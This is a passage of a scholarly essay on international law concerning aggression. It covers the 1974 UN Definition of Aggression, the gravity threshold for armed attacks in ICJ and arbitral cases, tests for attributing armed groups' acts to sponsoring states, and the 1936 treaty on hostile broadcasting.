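Article 5 begins with the rule that no political, economic, military or other consideration may justify aggression, which resembles Article III of the London Conventions. Romania valued this rule because Article 2 allowed the Council to excuse the state that had used force first. Britain thought the rule was perhaps only a truism. That is partly right, because the Council can consider all the circumstances when it decides whether an attack was aggression, and the ban on excuses applies only after it has decided that the attack was. The London Conventions were stricter because they applied the ban to specific acts.

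The second paragraph separates two kinds of responsibility. "A war of aggression is a crime against international peace", while aggression in general "gives rise to international responsibility". The Soviet and Thirteen-Power drafts had called armed aggression itself a crime. Several Western states had wanted to omit the legal consequences, and Britain argued that international law recognised individual guilt only for wars of aggression. The final wording let each side keep its position. Japan concluded that a single act of aggression outside such a war makes only the state responsible. The Soviet and Mexican delegates rejected the distinction, and Yugoslavia's delegate said it came from the countries that had done most to establish the Nuremberg principles. The drafters did not define a "war of aggression", an omission the Spanish delegate called one of the weakest points in the draft.

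Under the third paragraph, no territorial gain or special advantage resulting from aggression can be recognised. Egypt and Syria, which had lost land to Israel in 1967, wanted the rule to cover gains from any threat or use of force. Otherwise, a conqueror could keep its claim as long as nobody had formally called the conquest aggression. The committee kept the word "aggression" in the article, but stated in a note that this did not weaken existing law against acquiring territory by the threat or use of force.

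### What the Charter still has to settle

Under Article 6, the Definition does not widen or narrow anything in the Charter, including its rules on when states may lawfully use force. States had argued at length about those rules. The thirteen had wanted to say that states may defend themselves only after an armed attack, and that regional organisations need the Council's permission to use force. The Six-Power draft mentioned self-defence without that limit and treated force authorised by regional organisations as lawful if it was consistent with the Charter. Both sides could accept a reference to the Charter because each could keep its own reading of it. In 1974 the Colombian delegate still thought that the Organization of American States could identify an aggressor and act, while the Yugoslav delegate thought that only self-defence and force approved by the UN were lawful.

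The thirteen also failed to get their clause requiring self-defence to be proportionate to the attack adopted. They had argued that a definition without a first-use test would permit preventive wars, and that one without proportionality would permit wars of revenge. Opponents said that the attacker already had the advantages of surprise and choice of weapons, so the law should not restrict the victim's response. Others accepted that self-defence must be proportionate but did not think the requirement belonged in a definition of aggression.

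Article 7 protects the struggle of peoples for self-determination, in wording that newly independent and Western states read very differently. Article 8 requires readers to interpret each provision in the context of the others, so a government cannot, for example, quote the list in Article 3 and ignore the gravity test in Article 2. The drafters took the rule in Article 8 from the Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states.

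### Agreement on words

Consensus meant that no state formally objected, and governments could attach their own interpretations without reopening the text. They did so in the special committee and again in the General Assembly. Canada's delegate thought it would have been meaningless to adopt a definition that a permanent member could ignore. He also acknowledged that the compromises left room for different readings.

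Lawyers often consult the negotiating record when a text is unclear. Here the record shows that states disagreed about purposes, the effect of a veto and which acts are crimes, and that they accepted the wording because it left these disagreements unresolved, so a later court cannot find a shared intention on these points. The record is more helpful on invasion and bombardment, which all three groups of sponsors had listed in 1969.

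Julius Stone, an Australian scholar of international law, criticized the definition mainly for its ambiguities in *Hopes and Loopholes in the 1974 Definition of Aggression* (1977). He thought the negotiators had written their disagreements into the text without resolving them, so that each side could cite it to support its own wars.

Bengt Broms, the Finnish lawyer who chaired the special committee in its last session, defended the definition in 1974. He said it took account of the interests of small and medium-sized countries as well as the great powers, and would help build a more peaceful order, which mattered especially to a small neutral country like Finland. Benjamin Ferencz, a former Nuremberg prosecutor, conceded that much of the wording was vague but thought an imperfect definition was better than none.

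The delegates' statements support Stone on Articles 2, 5 and 6. But most of the loopholes were already in the Charter. A government that wanted to strike first could claim self-defence before 1974, and the Definition did not change that. It did make some other excuses harder to use. After 1974, a government that kept its troops in a country beyond the agreed date, or let another state use its territory for an invasion, had to explain why an act on an agreed list was not aggression.

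### What legal force it has

The Definition is annexed to a General Assembly resolution, which "recommends" that the Security Council take account of it, "as appropriate", as guidance. It therefore does not bind the Council. This wording supports the British delegate's statement that the Council's discretion remained "absolutely unfettered". Colombia took the most ambitious view and intended to treat the Definition as a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot override it even by treaty.

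Parts of a recommendation can bind states if they express customary law. In 1986, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ held that the paragraph on armed bands, Article 3(g), reflects custom. It referred to that ruling in 2005 in a case about Uganda's intervention in Congo. The court has not said the same of the Definition as a whole, whose status in customary law is controversial.

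In 1994, while drafting a statute for an international criminal court, the International Law Commission described the Definition as a guide for the Security Council, "not as a definition for judicial use", and noted that it dealt with states and not with the crimes of individuals. Wilmshurst observed in 2008 that the Council had rarely if ever used it for its intended purpose. At Kampala in 2010, governments used most of Article 1 and the whole list in Article 3 as the basis for a crime that a court could try.

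## When is force grave enough to count as an armed attack or as aggression?

The 1974 Definition lets the Security Council decide that a first use of force was too slight to be aggression, but it sets no minimum level of force. Article 51 of the UN Charter sets no minimum for an armed attack either. The lack of a minimum matters more there, because a state may fight in self-defence only if it has suffered an armed attack.

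Of the terms use of force, armed attack, act of aggression and crime of aggression, only the first and last have a clear place in a ranking by gravity. When the UN General Assembly (1974) adopted the Definition, it called on states to refrain from "all acts of aggression and other uses of force contrary to ...", so some unlawful force is not aggression. At the top of the ranking, a leader cannot commit the crime of aggression unless the state has committed an act of aggression.

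The categories "armed attack" and "act of aggression" only partly overlap. The first determines whether the victim may use force, while the second describes what the attacker did. The 1974 list of acts of aggression includes keeping troops in a host country after their permission has expired, but those troops may not have fired a shot, and the host would struggle to call their presence an armed attack. Conversely, a missile that destroys a barracks may be an armed attack even if the Security Council calls it only a breach of the peace.

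The two terms are closer in the French text of the Charter, which is as authoritative as the English. The French for "armed attack" in Article 51 is *agression armée*, and the French for "act of aggression" in Article 39 is *acte d'agression*. In French, an armed attack is therefore a kind of aggression, and a definition of aggression is the natural place to look for when a state may defend itself. The 1974 negotiators did not write their definition for that purpose, but the ICJ used it that way in 1986.

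### Nicaragua v. United States

The Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, took power in Nicaragua in July 1979. The United States at first gave the new government aid, but stopped the aid in April 1981, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm rebels in El Salvador. The United States then supported the contras, armed groups that fought the Sandinistas from Nicaragua's borders with Honduras and Costa Rica.

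People paid by the CIA also attacked Nicaragua directly, according to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). They blew up an oil pipeline at Puerto Sandino twice, destroyed five oil tanks in the port of Corinto, and fired rockets at a naval base. In early 1984 they laid mines in or near three ports. The American government did not warn ships about the mines, which injured people and damaged vessels.

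Nicaragua sued the United States in April 1984. The United States argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point and took no further part. It had already claimed collective self-defence, arguing that Nicaragua had attacked El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The United States had accepted the court's jurisdiction on a condition that prevented the judges from applying the Charter itself, so they applied customary law, which they thought was essentially the same as the Charter on the use of force.

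The judges distinguished "the most grave forms of the use of force", which are armed attacks, from less grave forms. They used the 1974 Definition's paragraph on armed bands to explain what an armed attack was. Sending an armed band into another country is an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack, rather than "a mere frontier incident", had regular troops carried it out. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack, though it may be an unlawful use of force or intervention.

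This test compares an armed band's actions with an army's, but the judges did not say how many soldiers, deaths or burnt buildings turn an army's frontier incident into an armed attack.

The court could reject the American claim of self-defence on easier grounds. Weapons had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels until early 1981, but the court held that even at its peak this traffic would not have been an armed attack, whoever was behind it. Nicaragua was responsible for some raids into Honduras and Costa Rica, but the court knew too little about them to say whether they amounted to an armed attack "singly or collectively". So it looked at how the governments had behaved. El Salvador did not publicly say it was the victim of an armed attack until August 1984, about three years after the American campaign began. Honduras and Costa Rica had not asked for help in self-defence, and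 the United States had never reported its actions to the Security Council.

Without that defence, the mining and the attacks on ports were unlawful uses of force. Arming and training the contras was also an unlawful use of force, but merely funding them was not. Whether the United States was also responsible for what the contras did is a separate question.

### What the victim may do below the threshold

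A victim of force too minor to count as an armed attack can protest, stop trading with the attacker, or turn to the Security Council or the International Court of Justice, but it cannot claim self-defence. The court held in 1986 that other states may not use force on the victim's behalf. It expressly left open how the victim itself may react, and mentioned only "proportionate counter-measures".

Most lawyers take this to mean measures without force. The judgment quotes the General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations, under which states must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force". Bruno Simma, a judge in the later Oil Platforms case, disagreed. He thought that the victim of a small attack could use force in its defence, as long as its response was equally small. Nobody expects soldiers to hold their fire while they are under attack, so the dispute is about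 what their government may do once the shooting has stopped.

### Missiles and mines in the Persian Gulf

During the Iran-Iraq War, both sides laid mines in the Gulf, and the US Navy escorted Kuwaiti tankers that had switched to the American flag. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit one of these tankers, the *Sea Isle City*, near a Kuwaiti oil terminal and injured six of the crew. Three days later American forces almost completely destroyed one Iranian oil platform and severely damaged another. In April 1988 the US warship *Samuel B. Roberts* struck a mine, which injured ten sailors. The United States responded by attacking two more groups of platforms and several Iranian naval vessels, including two frigates.

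Iran sued over the platforms. The International Court of Justice (2003) required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked it, and found the proof insufficient. The satellite pictures of the supposed launch site were unclear. A Kuwaiti officer said he had seen the missile pass overhead, but he made his statement ten years later, and the Arabic version left out the direction of flight. Searchers had found other mines with Iranian serial numbers near the warship. The judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

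The judges also thought that the incidents of 1987 would not have been an armed attack even if Iran had been responsible for all of them, partly because nobody had shown that Iran was aiming at the United States. A missile fired from more than 100 kilometres away could only have been set to hit something in Kuwaiti waters, and one of the mined ships was American-owned but did not fly the American flag. The point about the flag is sound, but the one about aim is harder to defend, because a state that fires blindly into a busy harbour can do as much damage as one that picks its target.

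However, the judges did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could justify self-defence, so the threshold may be lower than "most grave" suggests. They never explained how the two statements fit together, and *The Oil Platforms Case*, an article on the judgment, concludes that the court dealt with the law of self-defence inadequately. Iran's claim also failed, because the judges found that the attacks on its oil platforms had not interfered with the trade protected by its treaty with the United States.

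### Eight deaths at Badme

Two years later, arbitrators applied the threshold to a land border. On 6 and 7 May 1998, small Eritrean and Ethiopian patrols clashed near the town of Badme, on a remote, unmarked stretch of the border. Eritrea said Ethiopian militia had killed eight of its soldiers. Early on 12 May, at least two Eritrean brigades with tanks and artillery attacked Badme and several other places, where they met only militia and some police. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* (2005) records that Eritrea did not argue self-defence until the last day of the hearing.

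The arbitrators rejected the argument. They held that local clashes between small infantry units are not armed attacks, even if people die, and that Eritrea had therefore breached Article 2(4). Eritrea could not rely on its claim to the land either. Border disputes are so frequent, the arbitrators wrote, that an exception for them would leave "a large and dangerous hole" in the ban on force.

The result is easy to accept, since two brigades were far more than a fight between patrols called for, but the reasoning is broader than it had to be. The ICJ had considered scale and effects, which depend on the case, whereas the arbitrators excluded a whole class of incidents in a few sentences. Opinio Juris' *Eritrea Ethiopia Claims Commission Finds Eritrean Liability for Start of Conflict* (2005) suggests that the threshold may be an extension of proportionality: some skirmishes are so minor that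 they justify no response beyond the skirmish itself. On this reading, the Eritrean patrols could shoot back, but their government could not widen the fight.

### Adding small attacks together

A government can try to stay below the threshold by launching ten small raids instead of one large one. Lawyers have therefore proposed an "accumulation of events" doctrine, which treats a series of small attacks by the same state as a single armed attack.

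The ICJ has neither adopted nor rejected the doctrine. The words "singly or collectively" in its 1986 judgment suggest that the judges thought raids might be added up. In 2003 the court found that the Gulf incidents fell short "even taken cumulatively", and it would have had no reason to add them up if the total could not matter. But it has never found that a series of attacks did reach the threshold, or said how close together the attacks must be. In Oil Platforms, the United States argued more cautiously that the missile strike on the *Sea Isle City* was an armed attack on its own, and that the earlier incidents made it graver.

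The doctrine makes it harder to evade the threshold, but it also weakens the link between the attack and the response. If the victim bombs a base after the tenth raid is over, in response to all ten, its action looks much like the reprisals that the 1970 declaration forbids. The victim has a better case if it can show that an eleventh raid is coming. It must also prove who was behind each raid it counts, which the United States failed to do for the incidents in the Gulf.

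NATO faces the same problem with hybrid attacks, which combine methods such as sabotage and hacking. Each attack may be too small to justify force. The Lieber Institute's *The “Aggregated” Accumulation of Events Doctrine* uses a fictional scenario to examine whether the alliance's governing council could add such attacks together.

### The American objection

The United States does not accept that there is a gap between an illegal use of force and an armed attack. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2012 that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. The response must still be necessary and proportionate, so a few shots at a patrol would not justify bombing a capital.

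William Taft, one of Koh's predecessors, gave practical reasons against a gravity threshold after the Oil Platforms judgment. He argued that a threshold encourages governments to make small attacks in the hope that nobody may lawfully use force in response. It may also make the eventual war worse, because a victim that has to wait for a grave attack will probably respond with much more force.

The wording of the Charter supports the ICJ's threshold. Article 2(4) refers to force and Article 51 to an armed attack, and it would be odd to use two terms for the same thing. The threshold also guards against escalation. Shooting incidents are common on disputed borders, each side usually blames the other, and a government that wants a war can use one as a pretext, as the Soviet Union did after the shelling at Mainila in 1939. Its response must be proportionate, but the government is the first to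 judge what is proportionate.

Badme is good evidence for the threshold, but the Gulf is good evidence for Taft's case against it, since the mines and missiles there came one at a time over many months. An armed attack also allows other states to join the fighting, however, and on this point the ICJ's case for the threshold is stronger. Allies are not under fire and have time to go to the Security Council. If every exchange of shots entitled them to intervene, a quarrel between two patrols could become a regional war.

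### From a shot to an invasion

Take two neighbours, A and B, with a land border and a strait between them.

Suppose soldiers from state B, acting on orders, fire across the border and kill two members of a patrol from state A. This is an unlawful use of force, but under the reasoning of the Badme award it is not an armed attack. The patrol may therefore shoot back, but A may not shell B's barracks the next day. On the American view, A may use limited force to stop further shooting. The 1974 definition of aggression lists attacks on another state's land forces, but the Security Council could decide that this one was too slight to count.

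A month later, one of A's warships hits a mine in the strait, and ten sailors are hurt. If B laid the mine to hit A's ships, it has used force unlawfully, and the ICJ has not ruled out calling this an armed attack. A must prove that the mine was B's and, after Oil Platforms, would be wise to show that B meant it for A. A could add the shots at the patrol to strengthen its case, though two incidents a month apart barely amount to a series.

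Then B fires missiles at one of A's airbases and kills sixty people. Few lawyers would call this a frontier incident. A may destroy the launchers, and its allies may help if A declares that it has been attacked and asks them to. Bombardment is also on the 1974 list, so B has very probably committed an act of aggression. B's leaders may also have committed a crime, but this is less certain because a court would have to find that a single strike was a "manifest" violation of the Charter.

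Finally, B sends two armoured brigades across the border and occupies a province. This is an unlawful use of force, an armed attack and an act of aggression, and the leaders who ordered it have probably committed the crime of aggression. A's right to defend itself does not depend on what the Security Council calls the invasion.

### Cyber operations

Governments mostly apply the same test to computer attacks. The African Union's common position and a declaration by the European Union, both from 2024, compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of conventional force. If B's hackers open the gates of a dam and drown a village in A, A may defend itself, because the result is the same as if B had bombed the dam. If the hackers only copy government files, they have not used force.

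It is harder to classify an operation that wipes a country's bank records or shuts its hospitals for a week without physical damage. In 2019, France said that a cyber operation could be an armed attack if it caused considerable economic damage, and that several smaller operations could add up to one. Other governments have been more hesitant about purely economic harm. The classification matters even more for the United States, because Koh's position sets no higher threshold for an armed attack than for a use of force. Once an operation counts as force, the victim may respond with cyber or conventional force.

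Proof is likely to be a greater obstacle for cyber operations than it was in the Gulf, where the judges found Iranian serial numbers on mines from the same waters insufficient. Investigators often trace a cyber operation by its resemblance to a group's earlier work, which is the same kind of evidence, and a third state can copy the code to shift the blame. A government that bombs the suspected hackers on that basis could lose in court even if it identified them correctly.

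## When does a state answer for armed groups it supports?

A government can attack a neighbour by arming or paying a group to fight in place of its own army. Under the London Conventions of 1933, a state was the aggressor if it supported armed bands that formed on its territory and invaded another state. The 1974 Definition is narrower. Under Article 3(g), a state commits aggression if it sends an armed group to carry out grave attacks on another state, or is substantially involved.

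A state may break international law by arming rebels. Whether it is also responsible for the rebels' own acts, such as burning villages, is a separate question, which lawyers call attribution.

### The wording of Article 3(g)

The key word is "sending". According to the statements in *Defining International Aggression*, the French delegate said in 1974 that aggression did not occur until the bands had set out, and that organising or preparing them was not enough. On his reading, a government could run a training camp near the border for years without committing aggression, as long as nobody left the camp to attack.

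The armed group must be sent "by or on behalf of a State". A 1972 draft covered only sending "by a State", and the committee added "or on behalf of" a year later. If an intelligence service pays a private firm to recruit fighters and drive them across the border, the firm sends them on the state's behalf.

The group's acts must also be "of such gravity as to amount to the acts listed above", meaning the invasions, bombardments and blockades in the rest of Article 3. The 1972 draft had compared the group's acts with an armed attack under Article 51 of the Charter. The negotiators dropped that comparison and so avoided deciding whether the victim could defend itself by force. The ICJ restored the comparison in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment.

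The last words, "or its substantial involvement therein", are the least clear. If "therein" refers to the sending, the clause covers a state that helps its ally send mercenaries, but not one that supplies rebels already fighting in their own country. If it refers to the group's attacks, planning them might be enough. An earlier version had "collaboration", which some delegates strongly opposed. The next version had "open and active participation", which would not have covered most sponsors, since they work in secret. Indonesia thought "substantial" was superfluous because the idea already applied to the whole Definition.

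Ferencz noted in *Defining Aggression* that the negotiators had not resolved how much support a state could lawfully give to armed bands that attack another state. The final wording did not resolve the question either.

### How "organising" and "supporting" dropped out

In its 1970 declaration on friendly relations, the General Assembly had already adopted a much wider rule, which a state can break without sending anyone into another country. States must not organise armed bands for raids into another country, or encourage others to do so. They also must not instigate or assist civil strife or terrorism there, or tolerate organised preparations for it on their own territory, if the acts involve the threat or use of force.

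*Defining International Aggression* reprints two texts on indirect force that the committee on aggression considered in 1972. The wider text repeated the 1970 wording almost exactly, while the narrower one covered only the sending of bands that invade. Under the narrower text, a state facing terrorism or subversion by groups that another state had "organized or supported" could take reasonable steps to protect itself, but could not invoke self-defence against the sponsor. The Soviet Union accepted the narrower text. It agreed that the conduct described in the wider one was illegal, but objected that the wording would turn practically all interference in another state's affairs into aggression. The six Western sponsors of the 1969 draft wanted the list of aggressive acts to include the wider wording.

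The dispute extended beyond East and West. According to the 1973 report in *Defining International Aggression*, Guyana proposed adding "organizing or supporting" after "sending", and Indonesia and Uruguay made similar proposals. Guyana and Uruguay had both sponsored the Thirteen-Power draft, which did not treat indirect force as aggression. The United States proposed a longer text that included assistance to armed groups and "knowing acquiescence" in their activities. None of these proposals was adopted, and Wilmshurst writes that narrowing the text to "sending" finally made agreement possible.

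*Defining International Aggression* records that some delegates argued for narrow wording in 1970 on the basis of the purpose of self-defence. They said a state may fight back without permission because a direct attack leaves no time for the Security Council to deliberate, whereas help to rebels usually leaves time. Their opponents replied that a victim might only be able to stop repeated raids by mercenaries by attacking their base across the border, and that it could then be condemned as the aggressor.

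Some states suggested a compromise, according to *Defining International Aggression*. Certain indirect attacks could count as aggression under Article 39, so that the Security Council could act, without giving the victim a right of self-defence under Article 51. The negotiators did not write this into the Definition. Many of them also supported movements fighting colonial rule and wanted to protect them.

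Canada's delegate concluded in 1974 that the distinction between direct and indirect aggression was artificial. He said aggression depended on whether the force was great enough and attributable to the state. But the Definition contains no test of attribution, so the courts had to develop one.

### Effective control

Nicaragua wanted the ICJ to hold the United States responsible for killings, kidnappings and torture by the contras. In its 1986 judgment the court applied two tests.

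The International Court of Justice first considered whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so much under its control, that they were in effect part of the American state. If so, the United States would have been responsible for everything they did. The judges found that American aid had been crucial to the contras, but the evidence did not prove complete dependence.

The judges then considered whether the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the contras committed the abuses. They held that financing, training and equipping the contras did not prove such control, and neither did helping to select their targets and plan their operations. The contras could have committed these acts without American direction, so Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had directed or enforced the abuses.

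By contrast, the judges held that the CIA's attacks on Nicaraguan ports were acts of the United States, because Americans had planned and supervised them.

A sponsor still answers for its own conduct. In this case, that conduct included arming and training the contras and giving them a manual that encouraged them to break the laws of war.

Two judges thought the court had gone too far in holding that giving rebels weapons and logistical support is not an armed attack. Robert Jennings, from Britain, agreed that providing weapons alone was not an armed attack but thought that providing them along with other support might be. Stephen Schwebel, from the United States, argued that Nicaragua's help to the rebels in El Salvador amounted to "substantial involvement". The drafting history supports the majority on weapons alone, since the committee had repeatedly declined to add the word "supporting".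 It gives the majority less support when a sponsor also plans the rebels' campaign, because "substantial involvement" must cover something beyond sending armed groups.

### Overall control

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the ICJ's test in 1999, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims and Croats in 1992. Some of the charges applied only in an international war, so the appeals judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb army, which was fighting the Bosnian government, belonged to the Yugoslav side.

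The judges held that a state answers for an organised armed group if it has "overall control" of it. The state must equip or finance the group and also help to coordinate or plan its general military activity, but it does not have to order any particular attack. A state answers for the acts of a single person or a disorganised crowd only if it gave specific instructions or publicly approved the acts afterwards.

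The judges reasoned that an organised group has commanders and discipline, so a state that controls the group as a whole does not need to instruct each fighter. Such a state should not escape responsibility by leaving the details to the group's officers. Yugoslavia had paid the Bosnian Serb army and kept close links with its commanders, many of whom came from the Yugoslav army. The judges added that overall control might be easier to establish when the supporting state is a neighbour that wants the territory.

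### From money to a direct order

Suppose the Brigade, a disciplined rebel force in state A, is fighting A's government with help from state B. B starts with money and adds another kind of help each month.

| Help added by B | Are the Brigade's acts B's under effective control? | Are they B's under overall control? | B's own breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | No | No | Unlawful intervention |
| Weapons | No | No | Unlawful use of force, but not an armed attack |
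| Training | No | Not without a role in planning or coordination | Unlawful use of force |
| Target lists, agreed with the Brigade's commanders as part of a campaign plan | No | Yes, for the Brigade's acts generally | Unlawful use of force |
| A direct order to destroy a bridge, under B's supervision | Yes, for that operation | Yes, as before | Unlawful use of force, and possibly an armed attack |

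The tests lead to different results once B helps to plan the campaign. On the night of the bridge attack, another unit of the Brigade shoots prisoners in a distant town without B's knowledge. B answers for the bridge attack under both effective control and overall control, but for the shootings only under overall control.

Even if the attack on the bridge is attributed to B, A may strike back at B only if it was grave enough to count as an armed attack.

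### Srebrenica

The ICJ answered the Yugoslavia tribunal in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's case against Serbia under the Genocide Convention. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing Srebrenica in July 1995. Serbia had given these forces extensive military and financial support, and Bosnia asked the court to attribute the killings to Serbia under the overall control test.

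The court refused to use overall control to decide whether Serbia was responsible. It held that the test might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but that the tribunal had tried individuals and had not needed to rule on the responsibility of states. A state answers only for its own conduct, and the court found that overall control stretched the connection between the state and the killers almost to breaking point. The Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade on some important decisions, so they were not completely dependent on it. Bosnia had also not proved that Serbia instructed or directed the massacre.

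The judges did find that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide. It had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and knew there was a serious risk, but it did nothing to stop the killing. A state can therefore be at fault for failing to prevent a massacre that is not legally its own act. But the court did not order Serbia to pay compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that Serbia could have prevented the genocide.

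The International Law Commission also supports the ICJ's test. Its 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute the conduct of private persons to a state if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control "in carrying out the conduct", so the control must be over the act itself.

### Congo and Uganda

Two years before the Srebrenica judgment, the ICJ considered armed groups on both sides of a war. Ugandan troops had fought deep inside the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 1998. Uganda claimed self-defence because rebels based in eastern Congo, mainly the Allied Democratic Forces, had raided its territory.

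The court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government had been involved in the raids. Neither Congo nor anyone acting on its behalf had sent the rebels within the meaning of Article 3(g), so Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. The judges added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border did not seem a necessary or proportionate response to cross-border raids.

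Uganda had trained and armed a Congolese rebel movement led by Jean-Pierre Bemba. The court did not attribute the movement's conduct to Uganda, because it had no evidence that Uganda controlled how Bemba used the help. But it found that Uganda had itself broken the rules on intervention and force by giving that help. It based this finding on the 1970 declaration's passages on armed bands and civil strife, which it treated as customary law.

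The court declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by a group that no state has sent. Judges Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma thought it should have answered the question. In their view, a state should not lose its right of self-defence merely because its attackers came from a region where the government had lost control.

### Harbouring, and "unwilling or unable"

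By then, governments had begun to claim such a right. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001, the American government said it would make no distinction between the terrorists and those who harboured them. The Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, had let al-Qaeda operate there and refused to hand over its leader, Osama bin Laden. In October the United States and Britain began a war that removed the Taliban from power.

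The United States told the Security Council that the Taliban had made the attacks of 11 September 2001 possible by letting al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base. It did not need to claim that the Taliban had directed them. Its argument was close to the "knowing acquiescence" standard that American negotiators had failed to get into the Definition in 1973. The Council had recognised the right of self-defence in a resolution on 12 September, without naming Afghanistan, and few governments objected to the war. This is strong evidence that they thought the war lawful or at least excusable, but weaker evidence of a general rule, because the attacks were exceptionally grave and most governments did not recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government.

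A state may also be too weak to stop an armed group. In September 2014 the United States began bombing the Islamic State group in Syria without the Syrian government's consent. It told the UN that the group was attacking Iraq from Syria and that Iraq had asked for help. It argued that states may defend themselves when the government of the territory is "unwilling or unable" to prevent such attacks. Australia, Canada and Turkey made similar arguments.

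Under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, a state may use force in self-defence against an armed group in another country if that country's government will not or cannot stop the group. The doctrine does not attribute the group's attacks to the host state. Its supporters note that Article 51 refers to an armed attack against a UN member without specifying that the attacker must be a state. Critics, including Mexico and Brazil, have warned that it would weaken the ban on force. The government that wants to strike decides for itself whether its neighbour has done enough, and a poor country can lose its protection from attack because it cannot police its own territory. The ICJ has never endorsed the doctrine.

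Destroying a camp from which fighters are about to set out on an attack may be defensible even if the host has done nothing wrong, because the strike is aimed at the attackers. The doctrine does not justify bombing the host's army or replacing its government. For that, the state using force would need to show that the host was responsible for an armed attack, and harbouring fighters does not meet the test the ICJ set in 1986.

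### The Strasbourg judgment on eastern Ukraine

The European Court of Human Rights took a different approach in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, decided on 9 July 2025. Separatists had seized parts of eastern Ukraine's Donetsk and Luhansk regions in the spring of 2014, and Russia denied controlling the separatists. The court had already found that Russia had jurisdiction over the separatist areas from 11 May 2014, and it now held Russia responsible for widespread killings, torture and unlawful detention there.

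Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a state that controls an area abroad must secure human rights there, whether it acts through its own soldiers or through a local administration that survives because of its support. In Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, the judges relied on the presence of Russian troops, Russia's influence on the separatists' military strategy, its weapons and artillery fire, and its political and economic backing. Ukraine did not have to prove that Russia had ordered each killing. The court calls this "effective control" of an area, which is easily confused with the International Court of Justice's test of the same name, which concerns control of a specific operation.

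The case of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 shows the difference. On 17 July 2014, a missile fired from separatist territory destroyed the aircraft and killed all 298 people on board. The court did not need to decide whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired it, because Russia was responsible for the acts of both. Under the ICJ's test, that question could have been decisive. If a separatist had fired the missile, the claimants would have had to prove that Russia directed or controlled the operation, or that the separatists were completely dependent on Russia.

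The Strasbourg test has limits as a rule on aggression. It is part of a human rights treaty, and the judges were not deciding whether Ukraine had suffered an armed attack. It also works best where a group governs territory, and a sponsor whose fighters cross the border at night and return by morning may control none.

### How strict should the test be?

The effective control test gives a sponsor a reason to leave the final decision to the group. B can provide the money, the weapons and the list of bridges, and avoid responsibility for the explosions as long as it never sets a date. If B does give an order, A will rarely obtain a copy. The ICJ partly makes up for this by holding sponsors responsible for their own support, but B may owe much less compensation for supplying explosives than it would for destroying the bridges.

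The overall control test would close much of this gap, but it could also widen wars. If the Brigade attacks a city against B's wishes, A could claim that B had attacked it, bomb B's airfields and ask its allies to join in, even if B had been trying to restrain the Brigade. Armed groups sometimes want this outcome, because a war between the two states would bring B's army in on their side.

The courts developed these tests mostly to decide responsibility after the fighting. If a court makes a mistake, the wrong state may have to pay compensation, but that money can be returned, whereas a mistaken invasion can't be undone. This is a good reason to use the looser test for compensation and sanctions, and to require stronger proof of the sponsor's role before anyone attacks its territory. The compromise that some states suggested in 1970 would have had a similar effect, by letting the Security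 Council act against a sponsor without giving the victim a right to go to war.

This leaves the victim, A, at a disadvantage, because it may fight the Brigade on its own soil but must rely on courts and the Security Council to deal with B. Ukraine's experience shows that such remedies can achieve little. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and Russia refuses to carry out the judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

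## Can subversion or hostile propaganda be aggression?

A government can also try to bring down a neighbour without arming anyone, by broadcasting to the neighbour's people. The 1974 Definition covers only armed force, so a broadcast or leaflet alone is not an act of aggression. In the 1950s many governments wanted a wider definition. They spoke of "indirect" or "ideological" aggression, and often did not distinguish between propaganda for war, incitement to revolt in another state, and the spread of a political doctrine.

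Suppose country B's state radio broadcasts three programmes that people in country A can hear. The first is propaganda for war, in which a general urges B's citizens to take back a province that A holds. The second incites revolt, with an announcer telling A's soldiers to shoot their officers and storm parliament. The third spreads an ideology, with a professor explaining why B's economic system is better than A's. International law treats the three differently, though A's government may want them all off the air.

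### The 1936 Broadcasting Convention

Radio let a government reach people abroad without passing that country's censors. On 23 September 1936, two months after the Spanish Civil War began, 28 states signed a treaty on such broadcasts in Geneva. Its text, the League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), required each party to stop broadcasts from its territory that incited people to acts against another party's internal order or security, and to ensure that its stations did not incite war against another party. It also banned statements likely to harm international understanding that the people responsible knew, or should have known, were false. Governments had to impose these duties on private stations too.

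Under this treaty, B would have to silence the general and the announcer, but the professor could carry on as long as he told no damaging lies.

The treaty required states to take disputes to diplomats first and then to arbitration or a court. Several governments doubted that this would be quick enough. Belgium declared that the treaty did not affect any right it had to jam improper broadcasts. Spain, whose government was fighting a rebellion, reserved the right to stop harmful propaganda "by all possible means" if the procedure did not allow immediate action. The Soviet Union reserved any right it had to respond in kind, and thought the treaty created no formal obligations between states without diplomatic relations.

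According to *Influence of Radio* (1936), a report in New Zealand's Poverty Bay Herald, Italy took a prominent part in the talks but withdrew, and Hungary did not sign either. The convention did not bind Germany, Italy or Japan when it came into force in 1938. It also did not describe any broadcast as aggression, so a breach gave the other side a legal claim but no right to use force.

### Two propagandists at Nuremberg

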